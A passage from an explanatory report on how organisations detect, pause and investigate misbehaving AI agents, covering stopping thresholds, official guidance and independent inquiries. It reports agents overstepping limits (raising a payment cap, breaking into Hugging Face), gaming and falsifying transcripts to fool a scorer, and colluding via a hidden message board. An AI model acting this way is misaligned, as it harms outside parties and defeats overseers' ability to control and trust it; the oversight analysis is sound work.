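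When a team divides the questions, its verdict depends on who answers the one about origin. Without a machine-learning engineer, the team would blame the agent for about 40% of the prompt injections in the third row. An engineer who always denied that the model was at fault, perhaps because they had installed it, could clear every agent. If the team voted on each question instead, the manager and the analyst could outvote this engineer, and the team would still recognise the misbehaviour in the first row 34% of the time. A better remedy is to give the question about origin to an engineer with no stake in the answer.

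No single specialist can say whether an action was significant, so the team may want to score its significance together. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) shows why the median, or middle score, is safer than the average. If three people score an incident 3, 4 and 8 out of 10, the average is 5 and the median is 4. The person who scored it 8 could raise the average by exaggerating to 10, but the median would stay at 4.

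### Knowing whom to ask

Dividing the questions works only if each one reaches the right person. If the insurer sent the question about the task to the analyst and the one about the control to the manager, its chance of recognising misbehaviour under the strict rule would fall from 73% to 32%, which is no better than it would do with one specialist instead of three.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner called a group's shared knowledge of who knows what its *transactive memory*. A member doesn't need to know how the payment system works if they know that the analyst does. The idea explains how a team can know more than any of its members, and why it can lose so much when one person leaves. OpenAI seems to have lacked this knowledge in July, when the leaders of its response didn't know that another team had seen the message board.

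A list of specialists helps, but it needs to be more specific than a list of departments. The question about origin has at least three parts: whether someone at the company told the agent to do it, whether an attacker did, and whether the scaffolding was faulty. An engineer may be good at judging only one of these. Suppose the engineer is right 90% of the time about the scaffolding and 60% of the time about each of the other two parts. If the team must get all three parts right, as well as two other questions that it answers correctly 90% of the time each, its chance of recognising misbehaviour is only 26%. Giving each part to someone who is right 90% of the time raises the chance to 59%. That is still below the 73% for three questions at 90% each, because the team now has five questions to get right.

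The company could test its list by giving staff an old case and asking whom they would call about each part. This would show, before an incident, whether people would call different specialists about the same part or someone who has left the company.

### Being able to question a specialist

The manager and the analyst can't do the engineer's work, but they may learn enough to discuss it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this *interactional expertise*, which means being fluent in the language of a specialist field without being able to practise it. People acquire it mainly by spending time with specialists. A claims manager who has it might ask whether the engineer saw the text the model received or only the document on the screen, and that question might lead the engineer to find a hidden instruction.

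This is a little more than an auditor needs to rely on a specialist, because team members have to follow the argument as it develops. In Moosmann and colleagues' test, analysts often couldn't explain their correct verdicts, so a colleague who could only ask "are you sure?" would have learned very little from them.

Questions can also do harm. If the team's questions lead each specialist to correct a third of their mistakes, the chance of recognising misbehaviour rises from 73% to 81%. But if the same questions also lead specialists to abandon 5% of their correct answers, the chance falls to 70%, which is lower than if the team had asked nothing. Colleagues should therefore ask for evidence and leave the answer to the specialist. Someone who has picked up the vocabulary quickly may be the most tempted to push their own answer, and a manager may mistake that person's fluency for competence.

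### Writing down the answers before the meeting

The specialists should write down their answers before they hear anyone else's. Terzopoulou and Endriss give a theoretical reason for this, which applies to people who want the group's conclusion to match their own answers because this helps their reputation. If such people don't know the other answers and expect everyone else to be honest, their best choice is to be honest too. Once they know the other answers, they may do better by changing their own to match.

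Discussion can make a group less accurate even when it improves each member's judgement. *The interdependence of social deliberation and judgment aggregation* describes two models in which this happens and calls it a "tragic rise in competence". For example, if three people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 65% of the time. If discussion makes each of them right 63% of the time but also makes them always agree, their majority vote is right only 63% of the time.

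These are models, and real people may behave differently. But the models are consistent with one hidden-profile experiment, in which people found the best answer less often when they knew their colleagues' preferences.

The team still has to meet, because one specialist may have a fact that changes another's answer. The analyst might write that the agent breached a control by raising the payment limit, without knowing that the claims department makes an exception after storms. At the meeting, people should begin with the facts behind their answers. Each specialist can then revise their own answer and record what changed it, so that a later reader can tell whether the cause was new evidence or social pressure.

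Separate answers are also easier to correct. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that people can contest a decision more easily when the group has made its reasons public. If a manager remembers the storm exception a month later, the insurer can reopen the questions about the task and the control without redoing the engineer's work.

### A panel, an embedded team or one reviewer

A company could keep a standing panel of specialists for the whole organisation, put specialists in each team that runs agents, or train one person in all three fields. The table compares these designs, assuming the specialists divide the questions among themselves.

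| Design | Cost | Speed | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | Three people read each case | Slow, because all three must be free | Cases wait, or go ahead without a specialist |
| Specialists embedded in one team | Every team needs its own set | Fast for that team | They adopt the team's assumptions and miss similar cases elsewhere |
| One cross-trained reviewer | One person reads each case, after long training | Fast | Nobody notices what the reviewer doesn't know |

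A panel of three takes much more time than a single reader. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 runs a day, first-tier analysts passed on about 37 alerts. At 27 minutes per transcript, one reader per alert would take about 17 hours, or two people's working day. Three readers per alert would take 50 hours, or the working day of more than six people. The specialists also have to be available, and if each is free 80% of the time, all three are free only 51% of the time. If each has a deputy who is free just as often, every question has someone to answer it 88% of the time.

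Embedded specialists can answer faster and are more likely to know about an unwritten exception. But they have to judge colleagues they see every day, and those colleagues may come to give their advice less weight, as Estep's study of auditors suggests. An embedded team at the insurer might also conclude that its agent's behaviour was an isolated incident, without knowing that the same model had done something similar in travel claims.

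A cross-trained reviewer who is right 80% of the time on every question would get almost exactly the same results as three specialists who vote on each question. Under the strict rule, this reviewer would recognise misbehaviour 51% of the time and wrongly accuse the agent that stayed within its task 13% of the time. Reaching 80% is hardest on questions about the task, because no course teaches the customs of a particular claims department.

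A reviewer trained in security and machine learning could judge control and origin, and leave the question about the task to the claims manager. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time on each of their questions and the manager is right 90% of the time on the task, together they recognise misbehaviour 58% of the time and make the false finding only 6% of the time. Both rates are better than when three people vote on every question. This seems the best arrangement for a small company. A larger one could use it for ordinary cases and keep a panel for serious ones.

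The share of misbehaviour the company recognises depends heavily on which cases go to the panel. Suppose one cross-trained reviewer reads each case first, and the panel makes the finding without seeing the reviewer's answers. If the reviewer refers only cases with three yes answers, the company will recognise 37% of real misbehaviour, because both the reviewer and the panel must answer all three questions correctly. If the reviewer refers every case with at least two yes answers, the share rises to 65%. The panel will then have more innocent agents to clear, but it is better placed to do that than a reviewer working alone.

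## Who may stop an agent, and what to do when no one can tell

A panel of specialists may need days to decide whether an agent misbehaved. The agent can do a lot in that time, so someone has to be able to stop it before the panel decides. That person will usually know less than the panel, but stopping an agent takes less knowledge than judging it.

### Why stopping takes less competence than judging

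Anyone in an office may set off the fire alarm, although only an investigator can say how a fire started. Employers accept this because a needless evacuation does little harm compared with a fire, and everyone can go back to their desks afterwards. Pausing an agent is similar, because it isn't an accusation and the company can usually undo it.

The person who pauses an agent also doesn't need to know what caused the action, which is the question that takes the rarest knowledge to answer. Whether the cause is the model acting on its own, a hidden instruction or a fault in the scaffolding, the damage can continue, and a pause interrupts it. A claims handler at the insurer who noticed $3,000 claims going through without review could have paused the agent without seeing its transcript.

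The handler would still need to learn how to pause the agent without resetting it, which of its jobs are dangerous to interrupt, and who takes over the work. A company could teach this to everyone who works with the agent, even if it employs only one person who can trace a failure.

### How likely misbehaviour has to be

Suppose a needless stop costs S, and letting misbehaviour run does harm H. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the agent is misbehaving. If the company stops the agent, it wastes S when the agent was innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − p)S. If it lets the agent run, the expected cost is pH. Stopping is cheaper on average when

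pH > (1 − p)S

Adding pS to both sides gives p(S + H) > S. The company should therefore stop the agent when

p > S/(S + H)

If a needless stop costs $10,000 and unchecked misbehaviour costs $1 million, stopping the agent is justified once the probability of misbehaviour exceeds 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%. An analyst who is 95% sure that the agent has done nothing wrong should therefore stop it, but would be wrong to report a finding of misbehaviour on that evidence.

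H should include only the harm that a stop could still prevent. The insurer's 40 payments had already gone out, so H should include only the payments the agent might make next. p should cover attacks and software faults as well as misbehaviour in the strict sense, because they also cause harm.

Nobody will know these figures exactly, but rough ones are often enough. The threshold in the example would be 9% if the harm were $100,000 and 0.1% if it were $10 million. An analyst who puts the chance at 20% should stop the agent in every case.

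The rule also applies to the advice given at OpenAI on June 27 to let the evaluation run. If the port sweep alone implied a 5% chance of a threat to outsiders (an invented figure, reused here), letting the evaluation run was right only if stopping it would have done more than about a nineteenth as much harm as the threat could have done.

With a threshold this low, one worried person should be enough to stop an agent. Suppose three specialists look at 100 suspicious runs, of which five are dangerous. Each independently suspects 70% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the harmless ones, and the costs are $10,000 and $1 million as before.

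| Who has to want a stop | Dangerous runs missed | Harmless runs stopped | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0.1 | 26 | $0.4 million |
| At least two | 1.1 | 3 | $1.1 million |
| All three | 3.3 | 0.1 | $3.3 million |

Letting any one of them stop a run also costs less than stopping all 100 runs, which would waste $950,000. For the same reason, a paused agent should not restart while any of the three still has a serious doubt.

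### Where the rule works badly

A company that receives many false alarms can't simply follow the 1% threshold. In the earlier example, a monitor raised 209 alerts a day, and 4.5% of them were real. That is above the threshold, so the company would have to stop an agent for every alert and would waste about $2 million a day on needless stops. Stopping every time would still be worthwhile if each of the nine or ten bad runs could cause $1 million of damage, but a company facing that much risk every day probably shouldn't be running agents at all.

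Most bad runs will do less harm than that. If the average harm is $50,000, the threshold rises to 17%. Unsorted alerts are real far less often than this, but about a fifth of the alerts that first-tier analysts passed on were real, which is just above the threshold. This company should let analysts sort alerts before it stops anything, except for the kinds of alert that could mean a very large loss.

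It could also make its pauses shorter. If a day's pause costs $10,000 and the cost is proportional to time, a half-hour pause costs about $200, and the threshold falls to 0.4%. A half-hour pause is then justified even for an unsorted alert, provided the agent can resume where it left off. But 209 half-hour checks would take about 13 people a full working day.

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and four other agencies, describes an agent that installs security updates on a company's devices. Suppose such an agent is halfway through updating 500 servers, and a sudden stop would leave many of them unable to start, at a cost of $400,000. The formula gives a threshold of 29%. But the stop would cause this loss whether or not the agent had misbehaved, so the company should compare the full $400,000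 with p times $1 million, which gives a threshold of 40%.

The company can lower this figure by preparing a safer stop. If the agent can finish the current server and then start no more, the stop might cost only $20,000, and a 2% chance of misbehaviour would justify it. The agencies recommend "graceful degradation", meaning that a system keeps some of its functions when others fail. Somebody who understands the work has to design the stop before the agent is deployed, because a security analyst on call won't know which step is safe to interrupt.

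People also stop agents too rarely or too often when another team bears the cost. Suppose pausing the insurer's agent costs the claims department $2,000 a day in overtime, while further bad payments could cost the insurer $50,000. A day's pause is then justified once the chance that the agent is misbehaving reaches about 4%. If only $5,000 of the loss would come out of the department's own budget, its manager has a reason to wait until the chance reaches 29%. A security analyst who would be blamed for a loss but pays none of the overtime has a reason to stop the agent at the slightest suspicion.

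The insurer could correct this by charging the overtime to a central budget and having senior managers set the threshold for everyone. Harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face is harder to address, because an operator that counts only its own losses will set H too low.

### OpenAI's rules after the breach

OpenAI changed its rules after the Hugging Face breach. Some of the changes were in place when it published its technical report in August, and others were still plans.

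When one of OpenAI's AI monitors flags something worrying in an agent's reasoning or actions, a system notifies security and research staff, ideally within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, such as those about a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages responders at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

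Staff now need a good reason to let a run continue, whereas the June 27 advice apparently assumed the opposite. The new rule suits a low threshold for stopping, because half an hour of inconclusive investigation rarely brings the chance of misbehaviour below 1%.

An hour may still pass between the monitor's flag and the pause if the notification and the investigation each take the full 30 minutes. On July 11, agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and by 05:04 they had posted live credentials from Hugging Face's systems on their message board. Responders working to these limits could have been too late to prevent the posting, unless the monitors had raised an alert earlier, as OpenAI says they would have.

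The rule also depends on whether OpenAI counts benign triggers (accurate alerts about harmless behaviour) as false positives. If it does, responders could dismiss another alert like the one of June 27 within a minute because it came from a hacking test, without asking the test's designers whether the test permitted the sweep.

OpenAI is also developing severity levels that define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each requires. Its examples are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another company's security controls. The message board that an internal team noticed in May would have counted as unauthorised coordination, so under such a rule the team would not have had to work out for itself why the notes mattered.

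Other planned tools will let responders halt all evaluations of a given type, or all evaluations that use a given agent. This matters when agents in separate runs help each other, because stopping only the run that set off the alert would leave the others running.

OpenAI has promised to specify which teams must take part in a response and to clarify who has the authority to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment measures, notify affected parties and approve a return to normal. It doesn't say who will hold any of these powers, so an outsider can't tell whether a researcher who answers a page at night could keep a run paused against a senior manager's wishes, or who would have to approve a restart like the one on July 7.

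### Roles in the official guidance

Three sets of voluntary government guidance cover some of the same topics, but they focus more on how to stop an agent than on who should stop it.

In the practices they published in October, NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to write a policy setting out the response to each defined scenario, and to automate the policy's enforcement. They also recommend ways to block or terminate agents quickly, severity scores, drills, and a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Before resuming an agent's activity, an organisation should verify and strengthen containment. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices especially concern unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, so a company that only uses an agent would have to adapt them.

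According to Johnson, the agencies also want "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or test offline, and they want executives, once they know the risks, to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Executive involvement suits a restart better than an urgent stop, because an executive can weigh a delay against the danger but may be unreachable when an alert arrives. So a company could let responders pause an agent at once and tell an executive immediately afterwards.

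The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an agent stop by default and refer the matter to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. This helps only when the agent recognises the uncertainty. The insurer's agent wrote that a higher payment limit would let it finish, and carried on. The agencies also suggest monitors that can trigger a pause, and rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They advise companies to prevent agents from changing their own privileges, which would have blocked the change to the payment limit if the insurer had treated the limit as a privilege.

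The same agencies say that designers or operators, and never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. They ask organisations to assign responsibility for errors and to define who owns the risk, but they don't name a role that may stop an agent.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), goes furthest in dividing the work between teams. In its example, which companies are meant to adapt, senior leaders set the permitted uses and the escalation process. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and respond to incidents, and users report problems promptly.

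IMDA matches the response to the severity of the alert. Staff can review a minor alert at a scheduled time, but for a more serious one, the company may have to halt the agent until a human reviewer assesses it. For a catastrophic malfunction, the company should consider terminating the agent and switching to a fallback. IMDA doesn't say which team supplies the reviewer. If the product team did, the people who built the agent would decide whether to release it again. At the insurer, the claims manager would count as a user and could report a problem, but would have no clear part in deciding what the task allowed.

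IMDA also wants human approval before irreversible actions, including payments. The insurer's $500 limit was such a checkpoint. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 IMDA added practices for systems of several agents, agents from other companies, and automation bias (the tendency to trust an automated system too much).

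| | NIST, NSA and CISA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | IMDA, January version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Developers and testers of highly capable agents | Organisations that design, deploy or operate agents | Organisations that deploy agents |
| When to stop | In scenarios the organisation has defined in advance | When a situation is uncertain or a monitor finds an anomaly | When an alert is serious enough |
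| People with a stated part | Executives, in pausing and restarting, according to Johnson | Designers or operators, in deciding what needs approval | Leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users |
| Before a return to normal | Verify and strengthen containment | Use continuing evaluation to widen or reduce the agent's autonomy | A human reviewer assesses the agent |

### Competence and authority under EU law

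The European Union's AI Act makes part of this advice a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, override its output, and halt it in a safe state.

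The Act thus calls for competence and authority in the same person. This is compatible with letting a claims handler stop an agent, because the competence it describes is the ability to monitor a system and recognise when something is wrong. An overseer can have that ability without being able to tell whether the model, an attacker or the scaffolding caused the problem. Neither article prevents a company from letting other employees stop the agent too.

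The duty depends on what the system does. In its table of common agents, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent that screens job applicants in the high-risk category. An invoice-processing agent would be high-risk only if it also assessed people's creditworthiness. The insurer's agent would probably fall outside the category, because the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not claims for damaged furniture.

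These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July that the amendment had entered into force.

Companies may need the extra time. Nannini and colleagues note that the Act does not define an agent, and that in early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents. The technical standard on human oversight was still a working draft. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, may produce agents that evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, appointing a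 competent overseer won't make such an agent lawful.

### The overseer as a "liability sponge"

Critics of human oversight object that an overseer without real power becomes a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not control. The company can say that a person was in charge. Giving people the power to stop agents they can't judge could make this worse, because a junior analyst who let a run continue would be easy to blame.

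The objection is strong against some real arrangements. If one analyst had to handle all 209 alerts in an eight-hour day, they would have a little over two minutes for each. An analyst who missed a bad run would have failed at a task that nobody could do. Guidance to assign responsibility for errors can even help create a sponge, if a company gives one person the responsibility and someone else the authority.

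A company can hold each person responsible only for what they control. The analyst is responsible for applying the stopping rule to the evidence they had. The managers who set the threshold, gave the agent its permissions and decided how many analysts to employ are responsible for those choices. Pausing the agent automatically when nobody responds also helps, because the company then doesn't rely solely on an employee who may be tired or absent.

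The critic might answer that formal authority means little if using it damages a career. A company can test for this by counting how often overseers have stopped an agent and how often a manager reversed the decision, and by checking whether people who made needless stops later lost out in pay or promotion. Bank regulators proposed a similar test of a reviewer's influence. During a busy week, managers could also run one of the drills that the US agencies recommend, to see whether the analyst stops the agent and whether anyone complains. IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight works.

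The objection holds for an overseer who can only approve actions or report problems. It is much weaker for one who can stop the agent without anyone else's approval, has time to examine what it is doing, and won't suffer for a reasonable false alarm. Such a person will still miss some misbehaviour, which the company should treat as a known limit of its system, not as negligence.

### When no one can tell

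Sometimes the specialists will be unable to tell whether the agent misbehaved, for example because the logs have expired or two good engineers disagree. The panel should then record the finding as unresolved. If it had to choose between guilty and innocent, it might clear the agent just because nobody had proved misbehaviour, and other departments would take that as a sign that the model was safe.

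The company must still decide whether to restart the agent, and it can use the stopping rule again. Suppose one engineer at the insurer puts the chance of another bad run at 10% and the other at 60%. Both figures are above the 4% threshold for a day's pause, so the agent stays off for the first day despite the disagreement.

If settling the question would take another ten days, the pause would cost $20,000 in overtime and the threshold would rise to 29%. The engineers' estimates would then fall on opposite sides of it. A stop that was clearly right on Monday can become doubtful by the end of the week, and a manager with a backlog will quickly point this out.

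The insurer can restart the agent without settling the disagreement if it reduces the harm the agent could do. It could remove the agent's access to the payment settings and cap its total automatic payments at $5,000 until a handler has checked them. With at most $5,000 at risk, the threshold for keeping the agent off for ten days is 80%. Both engineers' estimates are below that, so the insurer can restart the agent under these limits. This works only if the limits hold, so the security analyst should test them first.

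An executive is well placed to make this decision, since it is about how much risk to accept for how much money. The executive needs to see both engineers' estimates, but doesn't need to know which engineer is right. If the engineers agreed on a single figure of 35%, the executive would not learn that one of them thought the danger was small and the other thought it more likely than not. The executive should also set a date to review the case, have the remaining records kept until then, and warn anyone else who runs the same model.

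### Who could do what in three organisations

A large AI developer can keep security staff and researchers on call at all hours, and a bank already has validators and internal auditors, but a firm of 35 people has neither. Covering all 168 hours a week takes more than four full-time employees, so the firm should set its agents to pause automatically at night or block them from making payments then. Its managing director may also own the business and use the agent, so most of the independent judgement has to come from an outsider.

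In each case, someone other than the agent's user or builder should hold a copy of the evidence, and someone other than the person with the backlog should restart the agent. The table combines OpenAI's rules, the official guidance, and the practices of banks and auditors, but no regulator or standard prescribes it.

| Task | Large AI developer | Bank | 35-person firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | Any on-call security responder or researcher can pause a run alone; it pauses automatically if nobody answers | Any SOC analyst or the business owner can pause the agent | Anyone who uses the agent can pause it; it pauses automatically outside office hours |
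| Evidence | The security team copies logs and transcripts to a system the agents can't reach | The security team keeps the records, and internal audit can read them | Whoever looks after IT saves the records and sends a copy to an outside security firm |
| Finding | The evaluation's designer or the product owner judges the task, a security specialist the control, and a researcher who did not train the model the origin | The business owner judges the task, a security analyst the control, and a validator who did not approve the agent the origin, with help from an engineer | The manager of the work judges the task, and an outside specialist judges the control and the origin |
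| Restart | A senior executive outside the project, after hearing each specialist's doubts | The staff who control model risk, at the business owner's request | The managing director, with the specialist's written advice |
| Review of the finding | Internal audit or a board committee, with outside evaluators for serious cases | Internal audit, with a specialist it chooses | A second outside specialist, for serious or unresolved cases |

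## What outside investigators and AI reviewers can supply

The 35-person firm would pay an outside specialist to judge whether an action came from the model. Even a very good one would lack some of the evidence, because the model's developer keeps it.

### Evidence that only the supplier has

Suppose the insurer's claims agent runs on a model it rents from an AI developer. The insurer has its instructions to the agent, the claim documents, the scaffolding's logs and the payment records, which are enough to judge whether the agent exceeded its task or breached a control. But the developer has the training history, which might explain why the model looks for ways around a limit, and may know whether the model has done so for other customers.

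The developer may also have the only full copy of the model's reasoning, since suppliers often show customers only a summary. The insurer's engineer read that a higher limit would let the agent finish, but if that sentence came from a summary, the full reasoning may have been vaguer or more damning.

The insurer should first ask the supplier to keep everything it has on the run, because the supplier's logs may expire within weeks. It can then ask for the full reasoning, the exact version of the model, and continued access to that version so the engineer can repeat the run. The supplier will probably refuse to hand over training data or other customers' transcripts, but it might agree to search them and report what it finds. The supplier is more likely to agree to these requests before the insurer signs the contract than after 40 bad payments.

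A supplier also has a stake in the answer, as Amazon did when it blamed "user error", so the insurer should ask for records and test results it can check rather than an opinion about who was at fault.

A developer can learn a lot from its own evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

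Its researchers then examined the worst case more closely, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library. They restarted the model from points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased, and regrets making strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what it wrote.

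*If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers who investigate worrying behaviour have largely found benign explanations. At Anthropic, however, the benign explanation came first, and investigation made it less convincing.

A customer could run similar tests if the supplier still offered the same version of the model. Unlike Anthropic, the customer could not examine the model's internal activity or training data. But Anthropic found no definitive root cause in the training data, so lacking access to that data may matter less than a customer would expect.

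### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and the third was chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices.

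They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and any concealment or collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreed period began on June 26, although nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later.

OpenAI had planned a visit of only two days. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. On a second visit, they tested how complete this collection was. They took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and could trace a quarter of them.

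OpenAI then invited the team back and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which it had already shared. This time it had searched for every agent that used the main message board, and the investigators could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in the collection. They learned from the fuller evidence that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. An outsider who relies on a host's selection can miss a central participant, even if the host chose the records in good faith.

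About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had earlier described their goal as stealing the test's solutions.

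The test itself contributed to the agents' behaviour. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into by the permitted method, and agents given an impossible task searched widely for ways to cheat. A security analyst reading an alert would be unlikely to know that some tasks were impossible, but someone who understood the test could have checked.

### What the investigation left open

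The report is clear about the task. Each agent was instructed to use one specified weakness, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. The report is less complete on how the attack began. No person ordered it, but agents gave each other assignments, and one researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation did not cover whether that training explained their behaviour, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, or how far the security compromise extended.

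Separating behaviour from security made the job manageable, since three people could hardly have done both in six days, but it left the investigators unable to confirm that their evidence was intact. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that hosted it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but they had no transcripts from those last days and couldn't rule it out. People who study an agent's behaviour need a security specialist to check whether their evidence has been altered.

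The transcripts had a similar problem. Agents had falsified some entries in at least 96 of them, about 7%. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none, but a successful attempt might not be visible in a transcript. So it matters that the auditor checks even normal-looking transcripts against an access log that the agent can't edit.

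### How independent was it?

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version. It also removed some information about how the main model was trained and used.

Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, objected that outsiders had, as far as they knew, examined the incident only "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". In September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to any information. Other critics argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can edit it and then decide whether to invite the investigators back.

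METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. According to METR's *Updates*, it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it needed OpenAI's cooperation far more than its money. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI redacted nothing else important to those conclusions.

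The footnote is a partial concession to the critics, but the published findings don't seem to favour OpenAI, since they describe hundreds of its agents attacking another company. The restrictions probably did more damage by preventing the investigators from asking some questions, such as why the June evaluation had continued after an alert.

METR's later work at Anthropic suggests that the formal terms of a review poorly predict how much a company will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. Two weeks later, METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. The newer terms entitled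 METR to tell readers this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust, although they still couldn't check those findings.

*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's own hacking incidents. METR initially has eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. While gathering transcripts for METR before the investigation began, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident.

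METR published its own proposal for such investigations on July 28, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The investigations would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedy would address the cause. The table compares the access METR wanted with what it got and with what a customer might typically have.

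| | METR's proposal | At OpenAI | A typical customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents | Can run the model while the supplier still offers that version |
| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, nearly complete by the third visit | Its own, perhaps with only a summary of the reasoning |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Whatever support the contract provides |
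| Training data | Search it and, ideally, test the effect of removing parts | Out of scope | None |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Until the records expire |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model with one fact changed.

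### How air-accident investigators share the work

Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony and can work with outside experts such as METR. They accept that the Hugging Face breach was less severe than a plane crash, but air-accident investigation is still a useful model because it depends on what the companies involved know.

After a major crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) divides its inquiry among specialist groups, which may cover the engines, the aircraft's structure, the weather, air traffic control and the crew's performance. An NTSB specialist leads each group. The airline and the manufacturers can join as "parties" and send technical staff, since few people know an engine as well as the company that built it. They may not send lawyers or insurers. The parties help establish the facts and can propose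 conclusions, but the NTSB does the analysis and determines the probable cause.

An inquiry into OpenAI's agents could have had separate groups for the hacking test, the security breach, the models' behaviour and the company's response. OpenAI's engineers could have served in these groups under outside leaders. The group examining the company's response would have had a reason to ask who gave the advice on June 27, what they knew and who had the authority to ignore it.

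The NTSB also controls what the parties may publish during an investigation. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed an open case with reporters. In the OpenAI investigation, the company itself decided what the investigators could publish.

Speed is the main difficulty in copying this arrangement. A full air-accident investigation often takes more than a year, by which time a developer may have replaced the model several times. But a company can use the same division of roles without a federal agency. At the insurer, internal audit could lead the inquiry and invite an engineer from the model's supplier to help establish what happened, but not to help write the conclusion.

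### What AI reviewers add

People could not have read all the evidence at OpenAI. A million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, is very roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. One person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length, and many of these transcripts were several times longer. Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits. That is about $300 per transcript, far less than a specialist would charge for 50 hours.

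AI reviewers can also search the same evidence for many kinds of behaviour. The investigators searched the full collection for 12, including attempts to warn a human about what was happening. They found that between three and six agents had briefly considered warning a human, and none had done so.

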